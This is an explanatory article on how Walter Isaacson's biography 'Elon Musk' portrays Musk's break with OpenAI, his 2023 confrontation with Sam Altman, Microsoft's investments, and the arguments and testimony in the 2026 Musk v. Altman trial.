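# Isaacson's "Elon Musk" on Musk's reaction to ChatGPT, Microsoft and Sam Altman

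## What Isaacson's biography says about Musk, OpenAI and Altman

*Elon Musk*, published by Simon & Schuster on 12 September 2023, is a biography of the entrepreneur who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Its author, Walter Isaacson, is a former editor of Time who had already written biographies of Steve Jobs and Albert Einstein. Part of the book is about artificial intelligence. Musk founded the research lab OpenAI with the software entrepreneur Sam Altman in 2015 and broke with it in 2018. Its chatbot ChatGPT and billions of dollars from Microsoft later made it the leader in the field. In February 2023, Musk called Altman to the offices of Twitter, which he had bought a few months earlier, and demanded to know how a nonprofit had become a profit-making business. He sued in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that jury selection in the case, Musk v. Altman, began in federal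 court in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026.

Six days before the book came out, Time published Isaacson's adaptation of its AI passages as *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023). The quotations from the February meeting and the talks and plans that followed come from this excerpt, whose wording sometimes differs from the book's. For the founding of OpenAI, the 2018 break and one chapter about Tesla, the source is the book itself.

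### Two years at Musk's side

Antonio Gracias, an investor and old friend of Musk, put Isaacson and Musk in touch by telephone, and they talked for an hour and a half. Isaacson later told the Economic Club that he had asked to spend one week a month with Musk for two years, because he did not want to base the book on a handful of interviews. He told Apple News that he had also set the condition that Musk would have no control over the book and would not read it in advance. Musk agreed immediately.

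Isaacson saw a good deal for himself. He told GeekWire that he was sitting in the conference room when Musk cut off outside companies' access to Twitter's data. But he got at least one event wrong. After hearing Musk say that he would not let Ukraine use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for an attack near Crimea, Isaacson wrote that Musk had switched the service off that night. In fact, it was already off, and Musk had refused to turn it on. Isaacson admitted to GeekWire that he had "made an interpretation", and he issued a correction. The episode has nothing to do with OpenAI, but it is a reason to separate what Isaacson watched from what he pieced together afterwards.

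Isaacson describes Altman as a "tightly bundled software entrepreneur, sports car enthusiast, and survivalist" whose polish covers a Musk-like intensity. Shivon Zilis is an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and at the time of the events was the mother of two of his children. Isaacson calls her Musk's intellectual companion on AI since OpenAI's founding. The Time excerpt doesn't mention that she had also served on OpenAI's board.

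### From Larry Page to the break of 2018

Musk's quarrel with Altman grew out of an older quarrel with Google. In 2012 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, persuaded Musk that machines might one day surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. He then raised the worry with Google's co-founder, Larry Page, who often put him up at his house in Palo Alto, but Page dismissed it. Isaacson writes that at Musk's birthday party in 2013, Page argued that machines overtaking humans would simply be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of being a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

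At the end of that year, Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind and tried to raise money to stop the sale. At a party in Los Angeles, he spent an hour in an upstairs closet pleading with Hassabis over Skype. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

In December 2023 the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) ran an account of what looks like the same argument at the party, but dated it to about 2015. If that is right, the argument came after the DeepMind sale, and Isaacson is wrong to use it to explain why Musk fought the sale.

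Musk next held dinners to discuss how to counter Google, and in May 2015 he urged President Obama to regulate AI, though he had little hope of a result. He then turned to Altman, and Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* reproduces the book's passage on what followed. At a small dinner in Palo Alto, Musk and Altman decided to found a nonprofit lab that would make its software open source, meaning that anyone could inspect, use and change it. Musk wanted "something like a Linux version of AI", after the free operating system that no single company controls. He funded the lab together with the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman.

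The diners discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than a large number of independent ones. They decided that a large number would be safer, reasoning that the systems would check one another, much as people band together against wrongdoers. This was why Musk wanted OpenAI to be open, since outsiders could build their own systems only if they had the source code.

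The new lab also ended Musk's friendship with Page. Musk personally recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) gives Sutskever's salary at the lab as $1.9 million. Musk told Isaacson that Page "felt betrayed" and "refused to hang out with me anymore".

Isaacson covers Musk's 2018 break with OpenAI in a few sentences that do not flatter Musk. He attributes it to Musk's "determination to develop artificial intelligence capabilities at his own companies". Musk thought OpenAI was falling behind Google and tried to persuade Altman to fold it into Tesla. The OpenAI team refused. Altman then took charge and started a for-profit arm, a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money. The Time excerpt omits Musk's view that OpenAI was falling behind and adds, in the sentence about the for-profit arm, that Microsoft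 made a major investment.

In Isaacson's account, Musk left OpenAI because he could not have the lab inside Tesla, and the for-profit arm came afterwards. The book does not describe him leaving in protest at commercialisation, though a reader who knows only about the 2023 confrontation could easily assume that he did. GeekWire's interviewer came close to that assumption, suggesting to Isaacson that Altman's commercial turn was a main reason Musk decided to start his own AI company. Isaacson's own summary in that conversation was that Musk decided he had "to do it on his own at Tesla" and broke with Altman.

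### ChatGPT, for cars

Isaacson writes very little about the launch of ChatGPT. The chapter on OpenAI's founding mentions it briefly, as the event that made "AI alignment", the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human goals and values, a hot topic in 2023. He covers the launch most fully in a chapter about driving, which a Tesla owners' forum reproduced under the heading *Cars that learn from humans*.

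Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on Tesla's Autopilot team, met Musk on 2 December 2022, two days after ChatGPT's release. Musk was thinking of moving him to Twitter. Shroff wanted to stay, so he needed to convince Musk that his project was too important to lose. "It's like ChatGPT, but for cars," he said. Tesla's existing software followed rules, such as stopping at a red light, that engineers had written in hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Shroff's team was adding a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to choose the car's path by imitating what human drivers had done in similar situations. The team trained it only on clips of people driving well.

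The pitch worked, and Shroff kept his job. According to Isaacson, Musk concluded from the conversation that Tesla would become an AI company, working in "the physical real world of factories and roads" as well as in the virtual world of chatbots. Isaacson adds that Musk was "already thinking about hiring a group of AI experts to compete with OpenAI".

That half-sentence changes how the later scenes look. The Time excerpt opens its account of 2023 with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March and Google's answering chatbot, Bard, and only then goes back to Musk's February meeting with Altman and the January meetings about Twitter's data. Musk was considering a rival to OpenAI the previous December, about two months before he summoned Altman to account for himself. His interest in a rival and his demand for an explanation could both have been sincere, but on Isaacson's evidence Musk was a prospective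 competitor when he asked to see the founding documents.

### The February meeting

Isaacson describes several worries Musk had about the new chatbots. Musk worried that systems controlled by Microsoft and Google might absorb the "woke-mind virus", his name for progressive politics at its most censorious. He also had the old fear that self-learning machines would turn hostile to humanity. His most immediate concern was that people could train chatbots to flood Twitter, which he owned, with disinformation, biased reporting and financial scams. Humans already did this, but he thought thousands of automated accounts would make the problem a hundred or a thousand times worse.

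Musk also had a personal motive. He had helped found and fund OpenAI, and he resented being "left out of the fray", as Isaacson puts it.

In February 2023 Musk "summoned" Altman, in Isaacson's word, to Twitter and asked him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. Musk challenged him to justify how he could legally turn a nonprofit funded by donations into a for-profit company that could make millions. Altman tried to show that everything was legitimate, and insisted that he was not a shareholder and was not cashing in. He also offered Musk shares in the new company, which Musk declined.

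Musk's meeting with Altman is the central scene of the affair, but Isaacson gives it only four sentences. He does not claim to have been present, and he quotes nothing either man said there. He does not say which documents Altman brought or what they contained, how Altman justified the change legally, how many shares he offered, or why Musk declined them. He offers no opinion on whether the conversion was lawful, which was Musk's question. He also does not describe Musk's temper. In a press summary that ventil.rs reposted, Musk "angrily" asks Altman to justify himself, but whoever wrote the summary added that word.

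After refusing the shares, Musk "unleashed a barrage of attacks on OpenAI", mostly in public posts. In the Time excerpt, Isaacson writes that "Altman was pained" by these attacks; the summary on ventil.rs applies the word to the meeting instead. Isaacson describes Altman as "sensitive and nonconfrontational", unlike Musk. Altman thought Musk had not gone deeply enough into the complexities of AI safety, but he believed the criticism came from real concern. In the chapter on OpenAI's founding, Isaacson quotes Altman directly about a three-hour tour of the SpaceX factory, where engineers scattered as Musk approached. On the quarrel, the only Altman quotes in the Time excerpt come from what he had told the journalist Kara Swisher, including that Musk is "a jerk".

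### Twitter's data, a patio in Austin and xAI

Musk needed data to compete, because chatbots learn from enormous quantities of text. Google and Microsoft had search engines, cloud services and email, while Musk had Twitter, with more than a trillion posts in its archive and 500 million new ones a day. He told Isaacson that the data was "a side benefit" he noticed only after buying the company.

Twitter had been fairly relaxed about letting other companies use this stream. In January 2023 Musk held a series of late-night meetings to work out how to charge for it, telling his engineers it was a "monetization opportunity". Isaacson reports that he also wanted to keep Google and Microsoft from using it to improve their chatbots. In July Musk temporarily capped the number of posts a user could view in a day. His public explanation, according to CBS News' *Zuckerberg launches Twitter rival*, was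 "data scraping and system manipulation". Isaacson writes that the scrapers Musk had in mind were Google and Microsoft. The limits protected a source of revenue and held back competitors while Musk was setting up an AI company that could use the same data.

In March Musk texted Isaacson about important matters that he could discuss only in person. Isaacson, who was finishing the book, flew to Austin and met him at Zilis's house. Musk had them leave their phones indoors in case someone used them to listen in, though he later let Isaacson print what he said. They sat by the pool, Musk and Zilis barefoot and cross-legged with their sixteen-month-old twins on their laps.

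Musk argued that human intelligence was levelling off because people were having too few children, while computer intelligence was growing exponentially and would one day dwarf it. He said AI systems could already teach themselves and might come to improve their own code. The singularity, when AI would race ahead beyond anyone's control, "could happen sooner than we expected". After a long silence, he wondered aloud whether Twitter was still worth so much of his time. He said he needed instead to get Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, launched and to make AI safe, adding, "That's why I'm starting an AI company."

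This was xAI, which the book spells X.AI. In the guide to the book by SuperSummary, *Elon Musk*, it is the subject of chapter 94 of 95, where Musk sees the need for a third competitor beside OpenAI and Google. He hired Igor Babuschkin, formerly of DeepMind, and said that he would run the company himself, which by Isaacson's count made it his sixth. In April he gave the team its goals:

- a bot that would complete programmers' code as they typed;
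- a chatbot to rival OpenAI's GPT series, with algorithms and training data that would ensure its political neutrality;
- a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, with truth as its guiding principle.

Musk's safety case rested on the last of these. He reasoned that a "maximum truth-seeking AI" would want to understand the universe, and would probably want to preserve humanity because people are an interesting part of it. This is a hope about what a curious machine would value, and Isaacson does not press him on it. He does note the resemblance to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a childhood favourite of Musk's, in which a supercomputer looks for the answer to life, the universe and everything. Isaacson is equally uncritical of Musk's claim to a head start. Musk admitted that he was far behind OpenAI in chatbots,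 but held that Tesla's cars and its humanoid robot, Optimus, put him well ahead in AI that can move through the physical world. Isaacson concludes from this, in his own voice, that Musk's engineers "were actually ahead of OpenAI" on the way to full AGI.

### Rescue, resentment and "demon mode"

Isaacson explains Musk's behaviour by two motives, without weighing them against each other. He calls the first a "compulsion to ride to the rescue" and traces it to the science fiction of Musk's boyhood, whose heroes, as Musk put it, wore their underpants on the outside but were at least trying to save the world. Isaacson told Apple News that reading these stories gave Musk "a sense of epic quest". The second motive is a founder's resentment at being shut out. An appetite for crisis underlies both and runs through the whole biography. "He is a drama magnet," his brother Kimbal says early in the book,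 and when Isaacson reaches 2023 he calls AI the biggest storm brewing and Musk the man most attracted to storms.

Isaacson seems to think Musk's fear of AI is real but intermittent. When an interviewer asked him in Gizmodo's *"He Has His Apocalyptic Moods"* whether Musk truly believed in the danger, Isaacson answered that such moods "don't last all 24 hours of the day".

In April 2026, shortly before the trial, Isaacson shifted his emphasis to Musk's anger at Altman. Webull's *Elon Musk's Biographer Explains How Sam Altman Triggered Elon's 'Demon Mode'* reports that he told the CNBC programme Squawk Box he had watched Musk's face go into "demon mode" "every time he talked about how he felt betrayed by Sam Altman". The phrase "demon mode" comes from the musician Grimes, the mother of three of Musk's children, and Isaacson had used it in 2023 for a cold, dark anger in which Musk did not shout.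 Isaacson was also harsher about Altman in the interview, saying that Altman moved in on a Pentagon contract when the rival AI company Anthropic lost it.

Isaacson was describing a face he had seen, but he made the remark from memory, some two and a half years after publication and on the eve of a trial in which betrayal was Musk's central complaint. The Time excerpt describes Musk as resentful and left out, but it does not use the word "betrayed" about him and Altman or mention demon mode. In the patio conversation, as Isaacson printed it, Musk does not mention Altman, and OpenAI comes up only as the competitor to beat. Isaacson may have withheld the stronger impression in 2023, or the lawsuit may have strengthened it. He told CNBC that he did not expect a settlement, because "a little bit of money here or there" could not end the dispute.

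## Musk's charge that OpenAI became closed, profit-driven and controlled by Microsoft

On 17 February 2023, the same month he summoned Altman to Twitter, Musk put most of his case against OpenAI into a single post. He wrote that he had meant the lab to be an open-source nonprofit and a counterweight to Google, but that it had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". The post ended, "Not what I intended at all." *Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create* (Hetzner, 2023) printed it in full.

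That post makes three accusations, and Musk added a fourth in March:

- OpenAI stopped sharing its work.
- A charity turned into a business.
- The lab he had founded to check Google fell under the control of Microsoft.
- Gifts from donors, his above all, built other people's fortunes.

Musk tends to run them together, but they rest on different facts, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

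### What Musk said from 2020 to 2023

Musk complained about OpenAI well before ChatGPT. In 2020 he posted that he had "no control & only very limited insight into OpenAI" and that his confidence in its safety was not high (Mollman, 2022, *Elon Musk’s history with OpenAI*). That September, Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Musk replied that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" (CNN, 2020).

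Under cross-examination in 2026, Musk recalled also telling Altman directly that the deal made OpenAI look "hypocritical" and that Altman should at least change the name (Robertson, Lopatto and colleagues, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Altman assured him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission, and Musk gave this as his reason for not suing then. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he lost the case because the jury found he had filed too late.

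In October 2022 Musk learned that Microsoft was planning a far larger investment. He texted Altman, "What's going on here this is a bait and switch", and said he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion. He added that he had in effect provided "almost all the seed, A and B round funding". These are investors' terms for a startup's earliest funding rounds. They are odd terms for a donor to use, but they fit his complaint that his gifts had become a startup's first capital.

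Altman sympathised with Musk's reaction but admitted no wrongdoing, answering, "I agree this feels bad". According to the exhibit text in *What’s going on here this is a bait and switch* (2026), he added that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up its capped-profit company, that Musk had not wanted it, and that OpenAI was "still very happy to do any time you'd like".

ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Musk called it "scary good" on 3 December, and later that month he said he had just learned that OpenAI was using Twitter's database for training. He paused OpenAI's access, saying he needed to understand its "governance structure & revenue plans". OpenAI had started as open source and nonprofit, he wrote, and "Neither are still true." He had no shares in OpenAI and no seat on its board, so Twitter's data was one of the few things he could withhold. By Isaacson's account, he was already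 thinking about a rival company, which gave him a commercial reason to withhold it too.

The post of 17 February came next, and Musk posted again on 15 March. *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’* (Mollman, 2023) reported the March post the next day. In it, Musk wrote that he was still confused about how a nonprofit to which he had given about $100 million had become a for-profit worth $30 billion, and asked, "If this is legal, why doesn't everyone do it?" The $100 million figure is well above the $38 million he cited at trial.

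Later that month the news site Semafor gave a less flattering explanation. According to its report, as summarised in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (Prakash, 2023), Musk had once offered to lead OpenAI, walked away when the others turned him down, and was "furious" when ChatGPT became a success. The description of Musk's feelings is Semafor's, and Fortune could not reach him for comment. The dates support only part of this explanation. Most of Musk's public attacks came after ChatGPT's release, but he had called OpenAI captured in 2020 and accused Altman of a bait and switch at least a month before the release. His grievance therefore predates ChatGPT, though its success may have made him angrier.

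### From published research to trade secrets

OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding statement that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The statement does not use the words "open source", and it encourages publication without promising it. Anyone reading it in 2015 would still have expected OpenAI to make its research public.

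The GPT-3 licence was a clear step away from the openness OpenAI's founders had wanted. Outside developers could send text to the model and receive text back through an API, but they could not see the model itself. Microsoft (2020) called its licence exclusive, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that this meant "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". OpenAI (2020) left the word "exclusive" out of its announcement and stressed that developers would keep the access they had. Both were describing the same arrangement, in which nobody lost access to GPT-3 but Microsoft became the only outside company that could build on its code. The founders had wanted openness so that outsiders could build their own systems, and on that reasoning Musk's "opposite of open" was fair.

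GPT-4's release strengthened Musk's case a month after he had called OpenAI "closed source". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains extensive test results but omits the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, the make-up of the training data, and the training method. OpenAI had publicized the size of GPT-3 in 2020, giving it as 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

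OpenAI gave two reasons for becoming less open, competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main one. Vice reported that he also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "we were wrong". OpenAI defended the change and did not deny it, which makes this the best supported of Musk's accusations. Sutskever's remark about competition also strengthens Musk's case, because OpenAI's founding statement had presented freedom from financial obligations as the lab's great advantage.

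### When the for-profit arm became "the main thing"

In the same 2015 statement, OpenAI said it aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a company that would have investors. Their returns would be capped, at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything beyond the cap would belong to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Most of the staff moved to the new company. OpenAI wrote at the time that it could create the most value by concentrating on new technology, "not commercial products", but it released its first commercial product, the API, fifteen months later.

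Musk accepts that a nonprofit can own a business, but objects if the business becomes too large relative to the nonprofit. He had discussed a for-profit OpenAI himself in 2017, and he accepted on the stand that one could be legitimate if it served the nonprofit and capped investors' profits. But "it can't far exceed the nonprofit," he testified, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026).

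This is why the size of Microsoft's last deal mattered so much to Musk. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026) describes three phases in his testimony. He was enthusiastically supportive, then somewhat uncertain, and then convinced that "they were looting the nonprofit". He said he reached the third phase in late 2022, when he heard about the $10 billion deal. At that scale, he said, "there's no way Microsoft is giving that as a charitable donation", as quoted in Reuters' *Musk Portrays Altman As Schemer Who Misled Him* (2026). An investor putting in that much would expect a large return, and OpenAI would have to run itself to produce one.

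Musk also answered his own question about why everyone doesn't do it. He told the jury that being a nonprofit gave OpenAI "the moral high ground" and a "halo effect", and that its leaders could not enjoy these and then switch to making profits. This is a good argument, because founders who could raise donations, recruit idealistic scientists by appealing to their mission and later sell stakes in the results would have an unfair advantage over anyone who had been open about starting a business.

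Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had the same concern in March 2018, when he wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of Altman's commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back", according to *Sam Altman*, an unsigned digest of the court filings. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the email in January 2026 when she let a claim against Microsoft go to trial. Scott, whose company later invested in OpenAI, was guessing at what the donors believed.

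The weakness of Musk's argument is that he never says how much investment is too much. He could accept $1 billion in 2019 and feel robbed by $10 billion in 2022, but the founding statement sets no limit between the two. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) notes that the 2015 announcement does not contain the word "charity", which Musk used constantly in court.

### Microsoft's $13 billion

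Microsoft invested in OpenAI three times before the confrontation of February 2023. Each deal set a target return, which in effect capped what Microsoft could collect before the remaining profits went to the nonprofit. The amounts below come from Quartz (2026) and the targets from the digest of court filings.

| Deal | Investment | Target return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
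| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

Musk's lawyers confronted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, with the $92 billion cap, which appeared in a January 2023 memo to his board. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that the cap would also rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate it would double in under four years unless OpenAI paid Microsoft off sooner.

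David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that under the 2023 terms OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to meet everyone's targets. The nonprofit's share of that was $6.08 billion, about 2.2 per cent, and Microsoft's was some fifteen times larger. Schizer asked whether Microsoft had contributed fifteen times as much as the organisation that created the technology. The nonprofit was also entitled to whatever was left after the targets were met, but the yearly increases would reduce that amount.

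Nadella replied that the lawyer should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'", since Microsoft could have lost everything. The table partly supports him. The multiple fell from 20 to 6 once OpenAI had produced results with the money, and OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected later investors to get less generous terms.

Musk alleged that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and the contracts are better evidence on that point than the high returns. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), the three deals gave Microsoft a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI, and a say in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. OpenAI kept the right to sell its technology as well, and the nonprofit's board still governed the company. In February 2023 it would have been accurate to call OpenAI "dependent on Microsoft",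 but the public facts did not show that it was "effectively controlled" by Microsoft.

Musk's best evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI came out later. In February 2022, Altman had shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Nadella vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others, as he acknowledged in court. Neither fact proves that Microsoft was running OpenAI when Musk wrote his post, but together they make his suspicion look much more plausible than it did at the time.

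Musk worried most about AGI. Michigan Public reported that he asked the jury whether they really wanted Microsoft to control it. The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to OpenAI's technology once it reached AGI. Piedmont Exedra reports that a restructuring in 2025 added those rights and abolished the cap on Microsoft's returns, though Luciano-Adams ties the AGI rights to the 2023 deal. If the 2025 date is correct, the contract still ruled out what Musk feared when he first raised the alarm, and OpenAI later gave up that protection. The restructuring left Microsoft with 27 per cent of the for-profit company and the nonprofit with 26.

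### The gifts and the offer of stock

Musk's personal grievance was that other people had grown rich on his donations. According to Michigan Public, he told the jury he had been "a fool" who gave the others "free funding" for a startup. He reckoned that his $38 million had become an $800 billion company.

Altman had told Musk in February 2023 that he held no shares, so the accusation in its simplest form does not fit Altman, but it fits OpenAI's staff better. According to the digest of filings, a company holding employees' interests received a target return of $150 billion in January 2023. This seems to be part of Schizer's $275 billion. If so, employees stood to collect more than Microsoft and about 25 times the nonprofit's fixed share. Musk's lawsuit also alleges that Altman profited indirectly, through stakes in firms that did business with OpenAI, such as Reddit and the chip company Rain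 AI.

Musk could have had a share of this wealth. Isaacson places Altman's offer of stock at the February 2023 meeting, but Altman's text of October 2022 shows that OpenAI had already offered Musk stock when it created the capped-profit company and was now repeating the offer. Musk testified that he refused because a nonprofit should not have a valuation or equity holders. "Frankly, it felt like a bribe," he said. If he had accepted, he would have profited from the change he was objecting to and would have found it hard to keep objecting.

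Whether "bribe" is fair depends partly on the terms, which the coverage leaves unclear. Reuters describes a chance to buy a stake, and a stake bought at full price would not have been a gift. OpenAI had also made its first offer years before the quarrel over the $20 billion valuation, when it had much less reason to buy his silence. Musk's refusal counts in his favour, as does his request that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm. But the refusal fits poorly with his own text about the "seed, A and B round funding". An investor left out of a company he had funded would want shares, and Altman seems to have read the text as that kind of complaint.

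## Altman's answer

On 23 March 2023 the journalist Kara Swisher read Musk's post of 17 February to Altman on her podcast and asked for his response. Altman said that most of it was not true and that Musk knew that. But he also admitted that one accusation was fair, because OpenAI no longer open-sourced everything, and said he thought its original plan to do so had been wrong (transcript in New York Magazine, *Sam Altman on What Makes Him ‘Super Nervous’ About AI*, 2023).

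OpenAI still published some of its work, such as the speech-recognition model Whisper. Altman said publishing GPT-4 could cause "some degree of havoc". Selling access through an API gave people many of the benefits and let OpenAI fix dangers as they appeared. He thought Google would otherwise have kept such models to itself, using them "secretly to make Google search better". This is a good defence against the charge of secrecy, but it does not address the founders' original reason for openness, which was to let outsiders build their own systems.

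Altman rejected the charge that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, claiming "true, full independence" from the company. Microsoft was a big investor but had no seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board, which mattered because that board governed the company. "Full independence" was still an exaggeration, because Microsoft had a contractual say in some major decisions and OpenAI needed its money. Nadella also disputed that Microsoft was in control, according to Fortune (2023). In May Musk made a milder version of the charge, telling CNBC he worried that Microsoft "may be more in control" than OpenAI's leaders realised.

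Swisher then asked Altman about Musk's attacks. Altman began with what he called a positive thing, that Musk "really does care about a good future with AGI". He then called Musk "a jerk" with a style he would not want for himself, and repeated that Musk cared and was "feeling very stressed" about humanity's future. Altman was criticizing Musk's manners and did not question his motives. In court three years later, he did question them, attributing Musk's attacks to jealousy of OpenAI's success.

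### Why OpenAI said it needed investors

Altman told Swisher that OpenAI had changed course for a "very simple" reason. Scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power, had turned out to matter far more than the founders expected. They looked for someone to give a nonprofit the capital this required and found nobody, and they also approached the government. So they set up the capped-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit. He said OpenAI could still make a pure nonprofit work if anyone would donate "tens of billions of dollars".

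Emails that OpenAI (2024) published in answer to Musk's lawsuit support this account. In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why computing power had become so important. A large cluster had once let a lab run more experiments at a time, but not a bigger one, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to join hundreds of chips and run one experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time, so a lab without a big cluster would now fall behind. In July Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used for training, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had about 100,000, and that building AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware.

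Donations fell far short of that. OpenAI announced in 2015 that its backers had pledged $1 billion. Musk testified that he gave $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Altman gave $3.75 million. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, raised about $50 million from charitable donors. Microsoft's $13 billion was about 260 times as much. OpenAI also needed to pay its staff more, but as a nonprofit it had no shares to offer them. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that it was losing people "pretty much only on comp".

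Some of the best evidence for the argument from cost comes from Musk. According to Brockman's notes of a conversation in November 2017, Musk warned that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. In December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI later sent him its announcement of the capped-profit company before publishing it. OpenAI says he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

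Still, Musk could agree that OpenAI needed billions without agreeing to every way of raising them. In January 2018 he had written that a major expansion of OpenAI would need "a major increase in funds donated". His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, made a similar point at the trial, reminding Altman that Stanford University had raised $3 billion, the same amount as Microsoft's first two investments, made before ChatGPT. But OpenAI was a few years old and, unlike Stanford, did not have generations of wealthy graduates to ask.

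Altman answered Molo by pointing to the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company: "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit." His figure is about right. According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, OpenAI was worth $852 billion by then, and 26 per cent of that is roughly $220 billion. The nonprofit can't simply spend this money, though, because it is held as a stake in a business. Altman had also told Swisher that if OpenAI became a multitrillion-dollar company, "almost all" of the value would flow to the nonprofit, but after the 2025 restructuring its share would be about a quarter.

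### Control of the new company

OpenAI's second defence is that Musk wanted a for-profit company too, as long as he controlled it. He had doubts about the nonprofit from the start. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp", meaning an ordinary American company, "with a parallel nonprofit". In July 2017 Brockman told Zilis, then the go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

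In the weeks that followed, the founders negotiated over a "b-corp", their name for a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Musk had his wealth manager register one on 15 September under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. He wanted to be its chief executive and majority shareholder. Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake of 50 to 60 per cent. Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk wanted 90 per cent, a figure that may come from a different stage of the talks.

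Musk set out his plan for the board in a mid-September email. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. OpenAI's summary of the email leaves out the part about this changing quickly and says he wanted "absolute control". Musk told the jury that he expected his majority stake to shrink quickly as more investors joined.

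Altman did not believe him. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he said that Musk described his control as temporary but refused to sign a contract saying so. The email partly supports Altman's suspicion. Under Musk's rules, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of his four appointees could have kept newcomers out and preserved his majority. Altman also recalled a "hair-raising" moment when the other founders asked who would take control if Musk died, and Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman told the jury that OpenAI existed partly because its founders thought no single person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

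On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he had feared Demis Hassabis would gain the same control. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," he wrote, adding that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

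Brockman remembered a more violent scene. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports his testimony that when Musk heard the others would not give him control, he sat thinking for several minutes and said, "I decline." Musk then stormed around the table, and Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Musk picked up a painting of a Tesla that Sutskever had commissioned for him as a friendly gesture, and asked when they would be leaving OpenAI. TechCrunch dates the meeting to late August. Musk had "a really good feeling" about the talks in his mid-September email, so they must have recovered if TechCrunch's date is right.

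The refusal was partly about principle, but Altman also wanted to be chief executive himself. In the same email of 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever told him that they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgment during the talks, and asked why the title mattered so much to him. Money was also a factor. Altman testified that Musk's proposed split of the shares undervalued Brockman and Sutskever, and that he wanted to stand up for them. Musk told the jury that the others wanted as much of the company as they could get.

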